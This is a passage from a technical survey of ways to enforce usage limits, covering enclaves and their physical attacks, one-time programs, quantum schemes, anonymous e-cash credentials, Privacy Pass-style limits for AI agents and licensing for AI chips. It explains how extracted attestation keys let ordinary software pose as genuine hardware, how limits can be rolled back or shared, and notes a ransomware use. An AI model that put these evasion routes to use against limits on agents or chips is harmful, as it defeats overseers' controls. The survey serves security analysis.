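Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this type as out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position and lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason for not planning any mitigations. Both companies had released software fixes for BadRAM, a 2024 attack that used $10 of equipment. Battering RAM gets past these fixes, and KU Leuven's researchers see it as evidence that the underlying hardware is still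 exposed.

The manufacturers' position is easier to defend for a cloud service, where the main threats are intruders who arrive over the network and other customers on the same machine. Locked doors and guards keep both away from the memory chips. A usage limit on the customer's own server normally has to hold in the situation that Intel and AMD exclude, where the attacker can open the case whenever she likes. She also controls the kernel already, so she meets TEE.fail's second requirement.

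### Ordinary software that passes as an enclave

A customer who read the payment key from one enclave could get around that enclave's limit. An extracted attestation key does more damage, because it also works against gateways that the developer has not yet installed. The customer can run an ordinary program, outside any enclave, that answers the developer's challenge with a signed statement that genuine hardware is running the genuine gateway. The signature is valid and the hash is correct, so the developer sends the payment key. The customer can then copy the key and make as many payments as the bank will accept.

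A rollback restores only ten payments at a time, but this leaves no count that applies to her. The fake gateway can keep reporting "six payments left" indefinitely.

The customer does not have to carry out the attack herself. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), say that an extracted key allows "any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". One person with a second-hand server could extract a key and sell it, or sell a service that signs false statements. This would not compromise the enclaves on other machines, but the developer could no longer be sure of dealing with one of them.

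The remedies for rollback do not help here. If the fake program has the payment key, it can skip ROTE's counter and pay. The machines in a ROTE group also use attestation to recognise one another, so an attacker with an extracted key could add a false member that discards counts on demand. Each false member uses up part of f, the number of broken machines the group can tolerate. Unless the group admits only one member per processor, the attacker could use a single key to add enough false members to outvote the honest ones.

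The same problem affects other hardware that relies on attestation. *TEE.fail* also covers graphics processors. The researchers ran work outside Nvidia's protection while passing its checks, which matters for limits on AI chips.

A manufacturer or developer can stop accepting a key once they know it has leaked, but a careful attacker gives them little reason to suspect a leak, because a false statement looks exactly like a true one. Many enclaves reported as running on the same processor would be a warning sign, and a limit on allowances per processor would keep the number of such enclaves down.

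A developer can also require the enclave to run on a rented server in a data centre, where the customer controls the software but cannot reach the memory chips. The developer would have to accept attestations only from processors that the data centre's operator has confirmed as its own, because a processor elsewhere could also produce a valid signature. The limit then depends on the operator, who has physical access to the server. The developer still has to guard against restored state, because a customer who controls the server's disk can restore an old sealed record as easily as on her own laptop.

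## Programs that can be run only once

An enclave has to keep a whole program secret while it runs, which gives an attacker many places to probe. In theory, a developer can limit a program to one run with much less hardware. For each bit of the program's input, the hardware only needs to store two short keys and one tamper-proof bit. Everything else can run on a computer that the customer controls.

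*One-Time Programs* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) introduced the *one-time program*, which lets a user compute a function f on a single input of her choice and reveals nothing else about f. The formal definition compares a user who has the program and may attack it however she likes with a user who gets only a single answer from a trusted server that computes f. The program is secure if the second user could produce anything that the first can, up to differences that no efficient test would detect. A *k-time program* allows k inputs.

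Green (2022), in a blog post also called *One-Time Programs*, gives the example of a document locked with a four-digit PIN. If the document is inside a one-time program that checks the PIN, a thief gets only one guess.

### Why unreadable code is not enough

*Obfuscating* a program means rewriting it so that it still works but nobody can learn anything from its code. Even if the developer could do this, the customer could copy the file and run each copy on a different input, because copying a program does not require understanding it.

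A few functions escape this argument, but only because a single answer can reveal all the others. Let f(a, b) = a + b, where a is the developer's secret and b is the customer's input. If the customer enters 0, the answer is a, and she can then work out every other answer herself. A program that prints a therefore meets the definition of a one-time program, because it reveals no more than one run would. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, call such functions *unlockable* and prove that no other deterministic function has a one-time program without trusted hardware. Their proof formalizes the copying argument for every deterministic function on which a usage limit would be useful.

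### A memory that gives out one of two keys

The hardware that Goldwasser and colleagues propose is a *one-time memory*. The developer stores two keys in it, k₀ and k₁, and sets a tamper-proof bit to 0. When the customer asks for one of the keys, the device does the following:

1. It checks that the tamper-proof bit is 0. If not, it returns an error.
2. It sets the bit to 1.
3. It returns the key she asked for.

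The device could also erase the other key, but Goldwasser and colleagues prefer that it never touch that key. A chip's power use or timing can reveal the data it processes, including a key it is erasing. Their design stays secure even if everything the device reads leaks immediately, as long as untouched memory does not leak and nobody can set the bit back to 0.

### A two-bit program, step by step

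A one-time memory does no computing, so the program has to run on the customer's laptop in a form that works only with the right keys. The computer scientist Andrew Yao devised such a form, the *garbled circuit*, in the 1980s. The developer rewrites the program as a circuit of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. Every wire in the circuit gets two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1. The developer then encrypts each row of a gate's table with the two keys that stand for that row's inputs.

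Take a program that checks a two-bit PIN, where the correct PIN is 10. It needs only one gate. The first input bit has the keys A₀ and A₁, and the second has B₀ and B₁:

| Input | Keys that open the row | Answer in the row |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | A₀ and B₀ | wrong |
| 01 | A₀ and B₁ | wrong |
| 10 | A₁ and B₀ | right |
| 11 | A₁ and B₁ | wrong |

The customer receives the four answers only in encrypted form and in random order, along with two one-time memories. One memory holds the keys A₀ and A₁, and the other holds B₀ and B₁. To try the PIN 11, she reads A₁ from the first memory and B₁ from the second. These keys decrypt one answer, which is "wrong".

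Now she wants to try 10. She already has A₁, but she also needs B₀, and the second device returns an error because its bit is set. Restoring her laptop from a backup brings back the encrypted rows but does not reset the device. If she copies the rows and her two keys, she can open the same row again, but she learns nothing new. The devices therefore limit how many different inputs she can try, not how often she can repeat one.

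In a larger circuit, most rows contain a key for the next gate instead of an answer, so the customer works through the circuit gate by gate. She must never get both keys for one input wire. In this example, also having B₀ would let her open one more row, but in a larger circuit, having both keys can undermine the secrecy of the whole program.

The construction needs one more step, because the usual security proof for garbled circuits assumes that the customer fixes her whole input before she sees the circuit or any keys. Here she can look at the circuit and her first key before she chooses her second bit. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore hide a random bit in each memory device, which releases it with either key. These bits disguise the circuit's answer, and the customer needs all of them to read it, so she must use every device and fix her whole input first.

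### What k runs cost

A program that takes an n-bit input needs n one-time memories. To allow k runs, the developer can supply k programs, each garbled with new keys, which takes k × n memories. If the bookkeeping agent's payment requests were 256 bits long, ten payments would need 2,560 memories. With 128-bit keys, these would hold about 80 kilobytes, and Green expects that thousands of such memories could fit in one USB device.

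The circuits are a bigger problem, because their size grows with the program's maximum running time. The size is manageable for checking an amount and a recipient, but not for running the agent's language model. A model with one billion parameters does roughly a billion multiplications for each token it generates. At 100 gates per multiplication and 32 bytes per encrypted gate, the circuit for a single token would take up about 3 terabytes, and the customer could use it only once.

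Ten separate programs also cannot keep a running total, because none has a record of what the others approved. They can limit the agent to ten payments of at most $50 each, but not to $200 altogether. Broadbent and colleagues describe a version that accepts a bounded series of inputs and stores the earlier ones, which could enforce a limit on the total.

An alternative dating from the 1980s is a shielded processor that decrypts and runs the whole program, much like an enclave. With a counter added, it can limit the number of runs, and the program stays about as small as the original. But the protected hardware has to do all the computation, and a leak of its one key defeats all the protection. Goldwasser and colleagues use their hardware only at the start, to supply the keys. They also showed that combining a small program with so little work in hardware would have solved a problem then open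 in cryptography.

Another advantage of one-time memories over enclaves is that they do not need attestation, because the developer fills them before delivery. If someone opens a device and reads its unused keys, that program loses its protection, but the stolen keys do not help anyone pass off ordinary software as genuine hardware elsewhere.

As of 2022, Green knew of nobody who had built one-time memories for real use. *One-Time Programs made Practical* (Zhao, Choi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a processor's trusted execution environment. In one version the environment enforces the single run directly, and in the other it serves only as the one-time memories for a garbled circuit.

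### One-time memories made from phone lockboxes

*One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel and colleagues, 2022) uses hardware already found in phones, either the counter lockboxes that protect iPhone passcodes or their equivalent in Google's Titan M2 chip. A lockbox releases its secret for the right password and erases it after too many wrong ones.

Suppose each lockbox allows one attempt. The developer puts k₀ in a lockbox with the password "0" and k₁ in another with the password "1", then shuffles the boxes. An honest customer who wants k₀ tries "0" on both. The box holding k₀ opens, and the other erases k₁.

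A dishonest customer tries "0" on the first lockbox only. Half the time it opens, so she knows that the other one needs "1" and gets both keys. To reduce her chances, the developer can split each key into ℓ parts, all of them necessary, and spread the parts over ℓ lockboxes. She then has to identify the right password for all 2ℓ lockboxes without a mistake, and her chance of success is

> (ℓ!)² / (2ℓ)!

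This probability is 1 in 2 for ℓ = 1 and 1 in 3,432 for ℓ = 7. It has to be far smaller if a single success breaks the program. By this formula, a 256-bit input needs 62 lockboxes per bit, or 15,872 in total, to keep the overall risk below 2⁻⁵⁰ (about 1 in 10¹⁵).

Eldridge and colleagues need fewer lockboxes because their design tolerates a cheater getting both keys at some positions. They convert the 256-bit input into a 752-bit codeword, chosen so that any two valid codewords differ in many places. A cheater who gets both keys at up to 16 positions still cannot assemble a second valid codeword, and a special kind of garbled circuit remains secure despite the extra keys. The design uses 14 lockboxes for each of the 752 positions, or 10,528 in total.

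These figures are calculated, not measured on a running system. Early exploration suggested that an Apple device can hold up to 1,024 lockboxes, or about $0.30 per lockbox on a $300 iPad. One run with a 256-bit input would then fill 11 iPads. Ten payments would take 103 iPads and cost about $31,000. A further technique could keep the number of lockboxes at 10,528 for inputs of any length if the customer entered a short fingerprint of her input, but it requires a very large amount of computation inside the garbled circuit.

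Real lockboxes often allow ten attempts. The developer can use up nine before delivery. Alternatively, the developer can choose each password from ten possible ones for "0" and ten for "1". Checking for one value can then take all ten attempts, so the extra attempts don't help a cheater.

The limit holds only if the phone's maker has built a chip that hides each password until someone tries it, counts every wrong attempt and resists tampering. The developer must also set up the lockboxes as prescribed, because the security proof does not cover a developer who cheats the customer. Apple reserves its lockboxes for its own system, so an outside developer has to bypass the phone's software restrictions to use them. Eldridge and colleagues call the practical uses "somewhat limited" for now.

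Manufacturers also have a reason not to open this hardware to everyone. Ransomware could store its decryption key in a one-time program that releases the key only on proof of payment from a public blockchain. The criminals would not need a server that police could shut down. Green warns that a few thousand lockboxes might be enough, and perhaps far fewer.

### Running a quantum program backwards

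Quantum physics seems to offer a way to do without trusted hardware, because nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. If the developer stored the program in such a state, the customer could not simply duplicate it. Broadbent and colleagues showed that she does not need to. With the PIN program, she can proceed as follows:

1. She runs the program on 0000 with a quantum computer and measures only the answer, "wrong".
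2. Measurement normally disturbs a quantum state, but the answer to 0000 was certain, so measuring it changes nothing.
3. She runs the computation backwards, which restores the program to its original state.
4. She tries 0001.

This is rollback without a saved copy, and it works for any deterministic function, meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input. With one-time memories, however, Broadbent and colleagues could limit any program, even one that processes quantum data, to a single run.

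One way around the result is to allow programs that sometimes give a wrong answer. *Quantum advantage for probabilistic one-time programs* (2017) describes such programs, which the researchers demonstrated with single photons. If errors are allowed, quantum programs can be more secure than ordinary ones.

### Functions with a random part

Two groups independently proposed nearly the same solution for functions whose output is partly random. Gupte, Liu and colleagues developed the theory in more depth in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024). Gunn and Movassagh were thinking of generative AI models when they wrote *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024). The customer chooses the input x but not the random value r, and receives the output f(x; r). Many digital signatures are produced this way, as is text from a language model that draws each token at random.

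For a one-bit input, the scheme works like this:

1. The developer chooses a secret set A of bit strings and sends the customer a quantum token that combines all of them.
2. For input 0, she measures the token in the standard way and gets a random string from A. For input 1, she measures it in another way and gets a string from a second set, which A determines.
3. She gives her input and the string to an obfuscated program on an ordinary computer. The program checks that the string is in the right set, calculates r from a hash of the input and the string, and returns f(x; r).

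Either measurement destroys the token, so she cannot get a string from the other set afterwards. Longer inputs use one such token per bit.

She could still feed the token into a quantum computer without measuring it first, as in the attack on the PIN program. But the answer now depends on the string. If the answer varies enough from string to string, measuring it also reveals which string she used, and she can no longer restore the token by running the computation backwards. This scheme does not protect the PIN program, because that program answers "wrong" for every string.

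The token's size does not depend on the program. An honest customer only has to store and measure the token, even if the program is very large. Gunn and Movassagh therefore think a small, noisy quantum device might be enough for a demonstration.

How much protection this provides depends on the definition of "one time". Gupte and colleagues compare several:

| What the program allows | Where it is possible |
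|---|---|
| Literally one query | Only for functions that one query reveals completely |
| Queries that the customer may undo, with at most one input on record at any moment | All functions, if obfuscation is perfect |
| No second evaluation, though she may learn other things | Random functions, if obfuscation is perfect, and some cryptographic functions with real code |

The second definition gives no useful protection for a deterministic function, because the customer can undo every query. Highly random output does not guarantee protection either. Gupte and colleagues construct a function that looks random to anyone who queries it once, but anyone holding its quantum program can learn the entire function.

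Gunn and Movassagh's security test assumes that someone measures the customer's whole first answer. But a customer could ask a language model a yes-or-no question and measure only the first word of the answer. If that word is practically certain, she can undo the computation and ask something else, no matter how random the rest of the answer would have been. She would need a quantum computer large enough to run the model, which an honest customer does not need.

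### A quantum count that cannot go back

Tokens for single runs have the same weakness as separate garbled circuits, because they don't remember earlier runs. Liu, Raizes and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications*, add memory, so that one program can keep a count or a budget. Each saved state has a signature that ties it to the serial number of a quantum token. If the state says "six uses left", the next use goes as follows:

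1. The customer creates a new token, which comes with a new serial number.
2. She uses up her current token on her input, the signed state and the new serial number.
3. The program checks the signature, computes the answer, and signs "five uses left" together with the new serial number.

The user can keep a copy of the old state, and its signature remains valid, but the program accepts it only with the old token, which she has already used up. She also can't prepare a spare, because nobody, including the person who makes the tokens, can create two working ones with the same serial number. The token therefore ensures that the state is current, which a signed count on an ordinary disk does not.

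The initial token hardly grows as the number of allowed runs increases, whereas the number of one-time memories needed grows in proportion to the number of runs. The customer can also transfer her remaining uses to someone else over an ordinary connection, which uses up her own token. In a pay-per-use version, she can run the program as often as she likes and later prove the total cost to the seller, after which the program stops working.

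Liu and colleagues prove these properties only for an idealised program that anyone can run but nobody can look inside. They leave versions in real code to future work. As with single runs, only answers the customer has learned count towards the limit, so she can still undo a query whose answer was certain.

### What this means for tool calls

A one-time program contains a secret and limits what can be computed with it. For the bookkeeping agent, that secret could be a key for authorising payments. The program would check the recipient and the amount, then compute an authorisation code that the bank recognises. This is better than using a TPM key, which signs a hash regardless of what the hash represents. Ten such programs would authorise at most ten different payments.

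But every payment has to reach the bank, which must reject repeated payments anyway, as with a phone's limited-use keys. The bank could therefore count the ten payments itself, at far less cost than thousands of one-time memories. The same is true of any other tool the agent reaches over a network. Its server can also change the limit later, whereas a developer cannot recall a one-time program.

One-time programs are more useful when no single server sees every use. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, Alice goes on holiday for September 2008 and wants her assistant to sign e-mails for her. She gives him a supply of one-time programs that sign only messages dated that month. The recipients share no counter, but he still cannot sign more messages than she allowed. She has to estimate in advance how many he will need to sign, and his signatures remain valid after she returns.

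## Offline credentials that expose overspending

A one-time program needs hardware that the customer cannot reset. If recipients don't share a counter, it is easier for them to accept the extra use and find out later who was responsible.

Suppose the developer gives the bookkeeping agent ten vouchers a day, each worth up to $100. Fifty sellers accept the vouchers without contacting anyone, and the developer reimburses them in the evening. If every voucher carried the customer's name and a serial number, two sellers who found the same number in their records could identify the customer who had spent it twice. But the sellers and the developer could also track everything she buys with the vouchers. The designers of electronic cash wanted a system that identifies only customers who overspend.

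### A coin that hides the spender's account number

*Untraceable Electronic Cash* (Chaum, Fiat and Naor, 1990), presented in 1988, describes electronic coins that shops can accept without calling the bank. Anyone can copy such a coin, because it is a string of bits. The scheme therefore builds the owner's account number into the coin in a way that keeps it hidden after one payment but reveals it if the same coin is spent again.

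Say Alice's account number is 1011. She picks a random string, 0110, and combines the two with XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the bits differ. The result is 1101. Neither 0110 nor 1101 reveals anything alone, but anyone who has both can combine them to get 1011. A coin works as follows:

1. Alice prepares k such pairs, each with a new random string, and sends them to the bank in disguised form.
2. The bank picks half of them at random, has Alice open them and checks that they contain her account number. It signs the rest unseen and takes a dollar from her account.
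3. Alice removes the disguise from the signature. She now has a valid coin that the bank cannot connect with her.
4. When she pays Bob, he sends a random bit for each of the k/2 remaining pairs. For a 1 she reveals the first string of the pair, and for a 0 the second.
5. Bob checks the signature and the strings, and later sends them to the bank.

If Alice spends a copy of the coin at another shop, that shop sends its own random bits. Wherever one of those bits differs from Bob's, the bank receives both strings of a pair. When k is 40, twenty pairs remain, so the chance that the two shops' bits all match is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

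Alice could still escape with the help of a second shopkeeper, Charlie. She tells him exactly what Bob asked and what she answered, and both shops send the bank identical records. The bank knows that one of them is lying but can't tell which, and it can't trace the coin to Alice. Chaum and colleagues therefore give each shop a fixed series of bits that differs from every other shop's in many places. Either part of the series stays random or the shop keeps its own list of spent coins, so that Alice can't spend the coin twice at the same shop.

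The bank could also frame Alice. In the improved version, she signs a set of hidden values when she withdraws the coin. The bank sees half of them during its check. To prove that she reused the coin, it must produce at least one of the others, which it can obtain only if she did reuse it.

### Refusal first, exposure second

These credentials expose a double-spender only after the loss has occurred. *Re: Info needed on observers* (1995), a post to a cryptography mailing list, points out that the double-spender may have disappeared by the time the shops deposit their coins, leaving the bank or the shop to bear the cost.

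The post describes an alternative called an observer, a tamper-resistant smart card that must take part in every payment. *Untraceable Off-line Cash in Wallet with Observers* (Brands, 1994) proposes an efficient cash system that uses one. The card prevents Alice from spending a coin twice, much as a TPM prevents an extra signature. If she defeats the card's protection and spends a coin twice, the bank can still trace her. Ferguson's *Extensions of Single-term Coins* adds observers to another cash system and also introduces coins that the owner can spend n times.

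### Ten uses a day from one credential

*How to Win the Clone Wars* (Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues, 2006) applied the idea to usage limits in general. One example is a car sensor that reports road conditions. Drivers don't want the reports to reveal their location, but the traffic service needs to limit how much false data a hijacked sensor can send. The scheme lets each holder authenticate anonymously up to n times per period, such as a day.

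The holder has a secret seed, a secret key and the issuer's signature on both, which the issuer made without seeing either. Her public key, pk, identifies her. For use number i, she computes two values from the seed, the day and i. One is a serial number. The other, F(i), looks random to anyone without the seed. The verifier sends a fresh random number, R, and she replies with the serial number and a tag:

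> T = pk + R × F(i)

Camenisch and colleagues write the tag with multiplication and powers, but the algebra is the same. The holder also gives a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that i is one of the n permitted numbers and that she computed the serial number and the tag correctly from values the issuer signed. She therefore has only n valid serial numbers a day and must repeat one on use n + 1.

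Here is an example with remainders after division by 101. Let pk be 37 and F(i) be 20. Seller 1 sends R₁ = 3, and seller 2, who gets the same voucher, sends R₂ = 5:

> T₁ = 37 + 3 × 20 = 97
>
> T₂ = 37 + 5 × 20 = 137, which leaves 36

Seller 1 can't work out pk from 97, because every possible key fits. If pk were 10, F(i) would be 29, and if pk were 40, it would be 19. But once the sellers compare records, they see the same serial number twice and can eliminate F(i):

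> pk = (R₂ × T₁ − R₁ × T₂) / (R₂ − R₁) = (5 × 97 − 3 × 36) / (5 − 3) = 377 / 2

Since 377 leaves 74, the answer is 74/2 = 37, the customer's key.

The verifier has to choose R. If the customer chose it, she would send both sellers the same R and the same tag, and the formula would become 0/0. R must never be 0, because the tag would then be pk and an honest customer would lose her anonymity. In the real scheme, the numbers are so large that two random values of R are almost never the same.

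If the customer rolls her laptop back to an earlier state, the agent starts again at the first voucher and repeats its serial numbers. If she clones the agent twenty times, the copies all produce the same ten numbers because they have the same seed. A seller who has seen none of these numbers will accept the vouchers, but each repetition is evidence against the customer.

The limit also depends on everyone agreeing on the date. If one seller accepts Monday's vouchers while another already accepts Tuesday's, the customer can spend twenty. An honest customer could be exposed as an overspender if her clock goes back to a day she has already used, because her new vouchers will repeat old serial numbers. Camenisch and colleagues warn that a dishonest verifier could try to cause this by manipulating the server that sets her clock.

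Most of the computing time goes into exponentiation, or raising large numbers to large powers. The holder needs 3 of these operations to obtain the credential and 35 for each use, and the verifier needs 20. If the limit is one use per period, the holder needs only 13. An earlier scheme by Damgård, Dupont and Pedersen needed 57 + 68r, where a cheat succeeds with probability 2⁻ʳ, or 1,417 operations when r is 20.

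### Accidents, proof and revocation

A sensor that restarts may lose its record of having sent a report and send another. The basic scheme would treat this as cheating and reveal the sensor's key. Camenisch and colleagues therefore offer a version that tolerates up to m repeats in a longer interval, such as a year. The verifiers still notice each repeat and can link it to the sensor's other repeats in that interval, but they learn the key only after repeat m + 1.

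Before the sellers compare records, a cheat can also use this tolerance to overspend m times a year without revealing her key. She could use m repeats at the end of December and another m in early January, so a further version counts repeats over a sliding window.

Other additions let the issuer act after a holder is exposed. In one version, overspending reveals a secret value that others could not have computed, so the issuer can prove the holder's guilt to outsiders. The issuer can also use that value to decrypt the holder's seed and compute all her serial numbers, past and future. In another version, the issuer revokes a credential by publishing an update that every holder except the overspender can use to renew their proof. A seller who has been offline since before the update would presumably still accept the old proof.

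### Privacy Pass and anonymous limits for AI agents

If the verifier is a website, it can check its records before it answers and refuse an overspender's request, so it does not need to identify the overspender. *Privacy Pass*, a set of internet standards for anonymous tokens, works this way.

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes how Privacy Pass could limit AI agents. Many agents reach a website from the same few network addresses, so a site that blocks the source of an attack may also block an AI platform's honest users. With Privacy Pass, the platform could instead allow each user 100 tokens an hour. For each token, the user's software picks a random 32-byte number, called a *nullifier*, and an issuer signs it in disguised form, as the bank signs Alice's coin. The website accepts the token if the signature is valid and the nullifier has not been used there before.

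These tokens have drawbacks. Issuing one token of the most widely used type takes about half a kilobyte of traffic. A user can't safely show the same token to two websites, because the sites could use it to link her visits. A website also can't cancel tokens that an attacker already has.

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) replace the batch of tokens with one credential, which the holder can present a fixed number of times without anyone being able to link the presentations (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026, *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography*). According to Cloudflare, the holder can use the full number at each website that accepts the credential. ARC therefore does not cap an agent's total activity, and neither do SAGA's contact limits.

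*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (ACT) store the remaining count in the credential, which an ordinary signed token can't do safely. In simplified form, a use goes like this:

1. The agent presents a credential that contains a nullifier and the number 3.
2. The website checks the signature, makes sure the nullifier is new and confirms that the number is above 0.
3. It records the nullifier and issues a new credential with the number 2 and a new nullifier.

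Restoring the old credential does not help, because the website has already recorded its nullifier. The real scheme hides the count so that the website cannot use it to recognise the agent. Cloudflare built a demonstration in which an agent gets a voucher for three requests to a pizzeria's MCP server. The website can also charge more for suspicious requests, or end the agent's access by not issuing a new credential. However, the agent must wait for each reply before making the next request, whereas it can present an ARC credential many times in parallel.

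Cloudflare's measurements show what the website pays for this. The totals below are for 1,000 uses, calculated from the time per operation:

| Scheme | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-use tokens (the faster type, VOPRF) | 99 ms | 57 ms | 156 ms |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 741 ms |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 1,785 ms |

ARC is about 70 times faster to issue but takes nearly five times as long overall. Both ARC and ACT require the issuer and the website to share a secret key, so fifty independent sellers could not accept the same credential without trusting each other not to forge it.

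*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system for web agents based on ARC. An organisation called an attester first checks the agent's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company. The agent then proves to a website, in zero knowledge, that the attester approved it, and receives an ARC credential. The proof includes a value that depends on the website and the current time window, so the agent can get only one credential per website in each window. If it exceeds the limit, the website can link the excess requests but doesn't learn who sent them. According to its introduction, this early draft has not had significant security analysis.

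It is unclear whether ARC will become a standard. The Privacy Pass working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, adopted it in October 2025 on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it, according to the history of the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025). The history of a companion draft, *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), shows that the group stopped this work on 22 July 2026 and decided to look at alternatives, after finding no attractive version whose presentations someone with a quantum computer could not link. Rescorla and Barnes say that their system does not require ARC.

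### What a verifier has to store

The schemes differ in what they do with a use beyond the limit:

| Scheme | What verifiers store | What happens to an excess use |
|---|---|---|
| Offline coin | Every spent coin and the spender's answers | The shop accepts it, and the bank identifies the spender later |
| n-times credential, with sellers who compare records later | Serial number, tag and challenge for every use | A seller who has seen the number refuses it; any other accepts it, and comparison reveals the holder |
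| Privacy Pass token | Nullifier of every spent token | The website refuses it, and the holder stays anonymous |
| ARC | A value for every presentation | The website can refuse it and link it to an earlier one, but the holder stays anonymous |
| ACT | Nullifier of every used credential | The website refuses it, and the holder stays anonymous |

A verifier that can't identify agents must store an entry for every use, whereas a gateway that can identify them needs only one number per agent. If a million agents each spend 100 Privacy Pass tokens in an hour, the nullifiers alone take up 3.2 gigabytes. The verifier must keep them for as long as it accepts the issuer's key, because the tokens stay valid until then. Daily vouchers are easier to manage because a seller who accepts only today's vouchers can delete yesterday's records once everyone has compared them.

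As with a gateway's count, all of the website's servers need to share one list of spent tokens, and restoring that list from a backup would make tokens spent since the backup valid again.

### The cost of comparing records in the evening

The scheme by Camenisch and colleagues formally guarantees that honest verifiers together never have to accept more than n uses of each credential per period. To benefit from this, a seller needs to know which serial numbers the other verifiers have accepted.

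Suppose k sellers each refuse vouchers they have seen themselves but do not compare records until evening. The customer can spend all n vouchers at every seller. If each voucher is worth v, the loss is

> (k − 1) × n × v.

A user with ten $100 vouchers can spend each one at fifty sellers. That makes 500 vouchers spent, 490 more than allowed, for a loss of $49,000. If the sellers wait a week to deposit the vouchers, the user can repeat this every day with a new set of serial numbers, and the loss can reach $343,000. The flight agent that used the same $1,500 at three airlines overspent in the same way, with a loss of $3,000.

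As with several gateways, comparing more often helps only against a slow agent. If the agent makes one purchase a minute, hourly comparison reduces the loss to $5,000, because the agent can spend only 60 vouchers before the comparison. But software may be able to visit all fifty sellers within the hour.

The abstract on Naor's web page for the 1988 paper states that double-spenders "are 'punished' by being exposed". Exposure deters a customer only if it costs her more than she gains. The mathematics reliably reveals an overspender's key, but the developer still needs a contract, a deposit or a court to make her pay. A deposit of $5,000 would cover the loss from overspending with up to six sellers but not with fifty. If the developer could recover money from only one overspender in five, the penalty would have to exceed $245,000 to make a $49,000 fraud unprofitable on average.

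### When exposure comes too late or names the wrong person

A seller can recover the price of a voucher, but many uses of a tool can't be undone. If the agent may delete ten records and deletes an eleventh, identifying the customer does not restore it. Nor does it undo an email that someone has read or a transfer that the recipient has withdrawn in cash. The usual answer is to reserve offline use for small, reversible actions and to require an online check or an observer for the rest. *Combating Double-Spending Using Cooperative P2P Systems*, by Osipkov, Vasserman and colleagues, instead proposes using a peer-to-peer network to prevent double-spending without a trusted online server or tamper-resistant hardware. Sellers with no connection at the time of sale could not use it.

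Theft can expose the wrong person, because the key in the tag belongs to whoever registered the credential. If a thief copies the vouchers from the customer's laptop and spends all ten, and the customer's agent then spends them too, the records identify the customer. The protection against framing doesn't help, since it stops only people who lack her secret key. Similarly, if the vouchers contain the developer's key rather than the customer's, a customer who overspends exposes the developer.

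Defenders of these schemes can reply that exposure is useful even when it does not lead to the thief. The traffic service only needs to know which sensor was hijacked so that it can revoke that sensor's credential. Revocation limits the loss to what the thief can spend before the sellers learn of the revocation. But it doesn't compensate anyone for that loss, and the sensor's honest owner can no longer use the credential.

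An AI agent has no money or reputation of its own to lose, so the key has to lead to a person or company that does. A customer who can register cheaply under new names also has nothing to lose, because they can abandon each name after overspending. Clients can also get around anonymous limits that refuse excess uses by lending each other their allowances. Rescorla and Barnes note that two clients can exceed their limits by colluding if they visit different websites. For example, an agent that reads only news sites could use the allowance of one that visits only shops, and vice versa.

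Cloudflare's proposal stakes the AI platform's reputation instead of the agent's. If the platform lets its users have too many tokens, the issuer can stop trusting it. A platform has more to lose than a throwaway account, but cutting it off would also shut out its honest users, which the tokens were meant to prevent.

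## Usage licences for AI chips

Exposing an overspender afterwards is too late for a government that wants to prevent a smuggled chip from training an AI model. Researchers have therefore proposed AI chips that would stop by themselves unless they had a valid licence for a stated amount of computation, regardless of whose data centre they were in. Here the chip is the holder, the data centre's owner is the host, and each operation the chip performs is a use.

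The idea of usage licences for AI chips goes back to two reports from January 2024, both responding to the export controls on advanced AI chips that the US introduced in October 2022. Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, divided the mechanism into a licence, a meter that tracks how much work the chip has done, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed in *Secure, Governable Chips* that every high-end AI chip contain a protected security module. The module would block the chip unless its software and, where required, its licence were up to date. A smuggled chip would soon stop working, because its new owner could not renew the licence.

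### How the chip checks a licence

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a simple version that needs only new firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. Each chip has a device ID that its owner can read but not change, and ideally a secret key with which it signs statements about itself. A licence then works as follows:

1. The owner sends the device ID to the regulator, by email if necessary.
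2. The regulator signs a licence that contains the device ID, a licence number and an allowance.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the device ID is its own, that the allowance is reasonable and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. The chip stores the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
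5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The chip needs no internet connection for this, so Petrie and others call the scheme *offline licensing*. The device ID stops an owner from using one licence on a thousand chips, and the licence number stops them from using it twice on the same chip. Each new number must be strictly higher than the last one used. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe a chip that rejects any number lower than the last one used. Read literally, that rule would accept an equal number, so the owner could load the latest licence again and again.

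The chip must store the last licence number where the owner can't restore an earlier one, as a TPM does with its counters. Petrie suggests fuses inside the chip, which the chip can blow but nobody can repair. Chips already use such fuses to reject outdated firmware, and perhaps only tens or hundreds are still free. If each licence uses one fuse, 100 fuses last eight years with 30-day licences but little more than three months with daily ones. A regulator needs short licences to cut off a chip at short notice, so the supply of fuses limits how quickly it can act.

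A chip without suitable memory could instead send the regulator a new random number to sign each time it starts, but the owner would then need a new signature after every restart.

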